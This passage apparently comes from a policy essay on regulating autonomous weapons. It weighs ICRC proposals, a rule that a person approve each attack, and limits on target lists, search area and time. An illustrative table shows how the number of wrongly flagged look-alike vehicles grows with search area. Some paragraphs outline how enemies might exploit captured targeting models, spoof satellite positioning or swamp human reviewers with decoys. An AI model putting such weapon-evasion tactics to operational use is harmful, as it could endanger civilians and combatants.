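The middle positions are closer together than the slogans make them seem. The ICRC writes that "the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons," and Michael told senators that autonomous systems carry "different risk levels". Stop Killer Robots would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, and restrict the rest, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

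The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes that the ban cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". It would also restore the limit to objects that are military by nature, which governments had removed from their draft. The ICRC's reason is that other objects change status. A bus may carry soldiers in the morning and only civilians by the afternoon, while a tank remains a military object.

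People would still die under this rule, because tanks have crews. And the rule is only as good as the model's labels.

An enemy that captures a weapon and reads its target list can learn that vans are not on it and move soldiers into them, which tempts the other side to add vans. But the list also lets outsiders check whether an army keeps its promises about what it will target. Only the lack of encryption on the computer allowed Ukrainian examiners to report that Russian drones were looking for propane tanks. A label for infantry would not prove a violation, since the software might use it to avoid people. Encryption would end such checks altogether.

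In August 2026 experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people, according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons*. An unconfirmed Ukrainian account, published two months earlier, describes such a case involving ten "Terminator" drones. The ICRC argues that a ban works best before such weapons exist. Some drone software already labels foot soldiers, so an army could make its drones target people autonomously by changing the settings.

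### Small areas and short times

A limit on area or time still works when the model is wrong, unlike a list of targets. If a region has two harmless vehicles per square kilometre that resemble a target, a group of drones would encounter about two of them when searching one square kilometre and about 50 when searching 25.

| Area searched | Look-alikes present | Wrongly flagged at a 5% error rate | Wrongly flagged at 50% | Wrongly flagged if the model is always wrong |
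|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km² | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 km² | 50 | 2.5 | 25 | 50 |

However badly an opponent fools the model, the drones in the small area can't flag more than two harmless vehicles.

Limits on when and where a weapon can attack have to be hard to fool. A timer meets this requirement because painting a target to deceive a recognition model doesn't affect a clock. A geographic boundary depends on the drone's estimate of its position, which an enemy can disrupt by jamming or spoofing satellite signals. Drones that compare the ground with stored pictures avoid that problem, but they depend on image matching, which can also be vulnerable to visual deception.

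An enemy who captures a drone can learn the limits set for that mission, but the next mission can have different ones. The ICRC also recommends that weapons destroy or disable themselves where necessary. This recommendation is meant to protect civilians, but a weapon that destroys itself when its time runs out also destroys its model, if the mechanism works. Time limits have a military drawback, because an enemy who knows that drones search for ten minutes can stay under cover until the search ends.

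### Places with few civilians

Militaries already use most of their autonomous weapons where civilians are absent or behind barriers, according to the ICRC, and a person usually supervises them. Scharre thought in 2016 that militaries could probably use such weapons lawfully under the sea and against military vehicles away from civilians.

Ukraine's interceptor drones are perhaps the best current example. One that automates 95% of the interception has passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region, according to *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds*. A fooled interceptor would usually just be wasted, though it could also hit a friendly drone. Interceptors that defend cities mostly fall on friendly territory, so the enemy can't easily recover a copy of the model.

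Restricting drone attacks to unpopulated areas is less effective on land. Civilians return to fields and roads without telling anyone, and an enemy who learns of the restriction has a reason to park vehicles in villages.

### A person who approves each attack

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous attack, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers by commanders. It argues that without a few seconds to think, an operator simply approves whatever the system proposes. Five seconds is enough to notice in a clear picture that a "tank" is a tractor, but not to find out who is in a lorry.

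A captured model would help an enemy overload human reviewers. If the enemy learned from it which cheap objects set off false alarms and scattered 1,000 of them, one person taking five seconds over each would need about 83 minutes to clear them.

Jamming is the simplest way for an enemy to get around a requirement for human approval, because the enemy chooses when to jam. Commanders would be most tempted to waive the requirement when the enemy most wants the drones to depend on the model.
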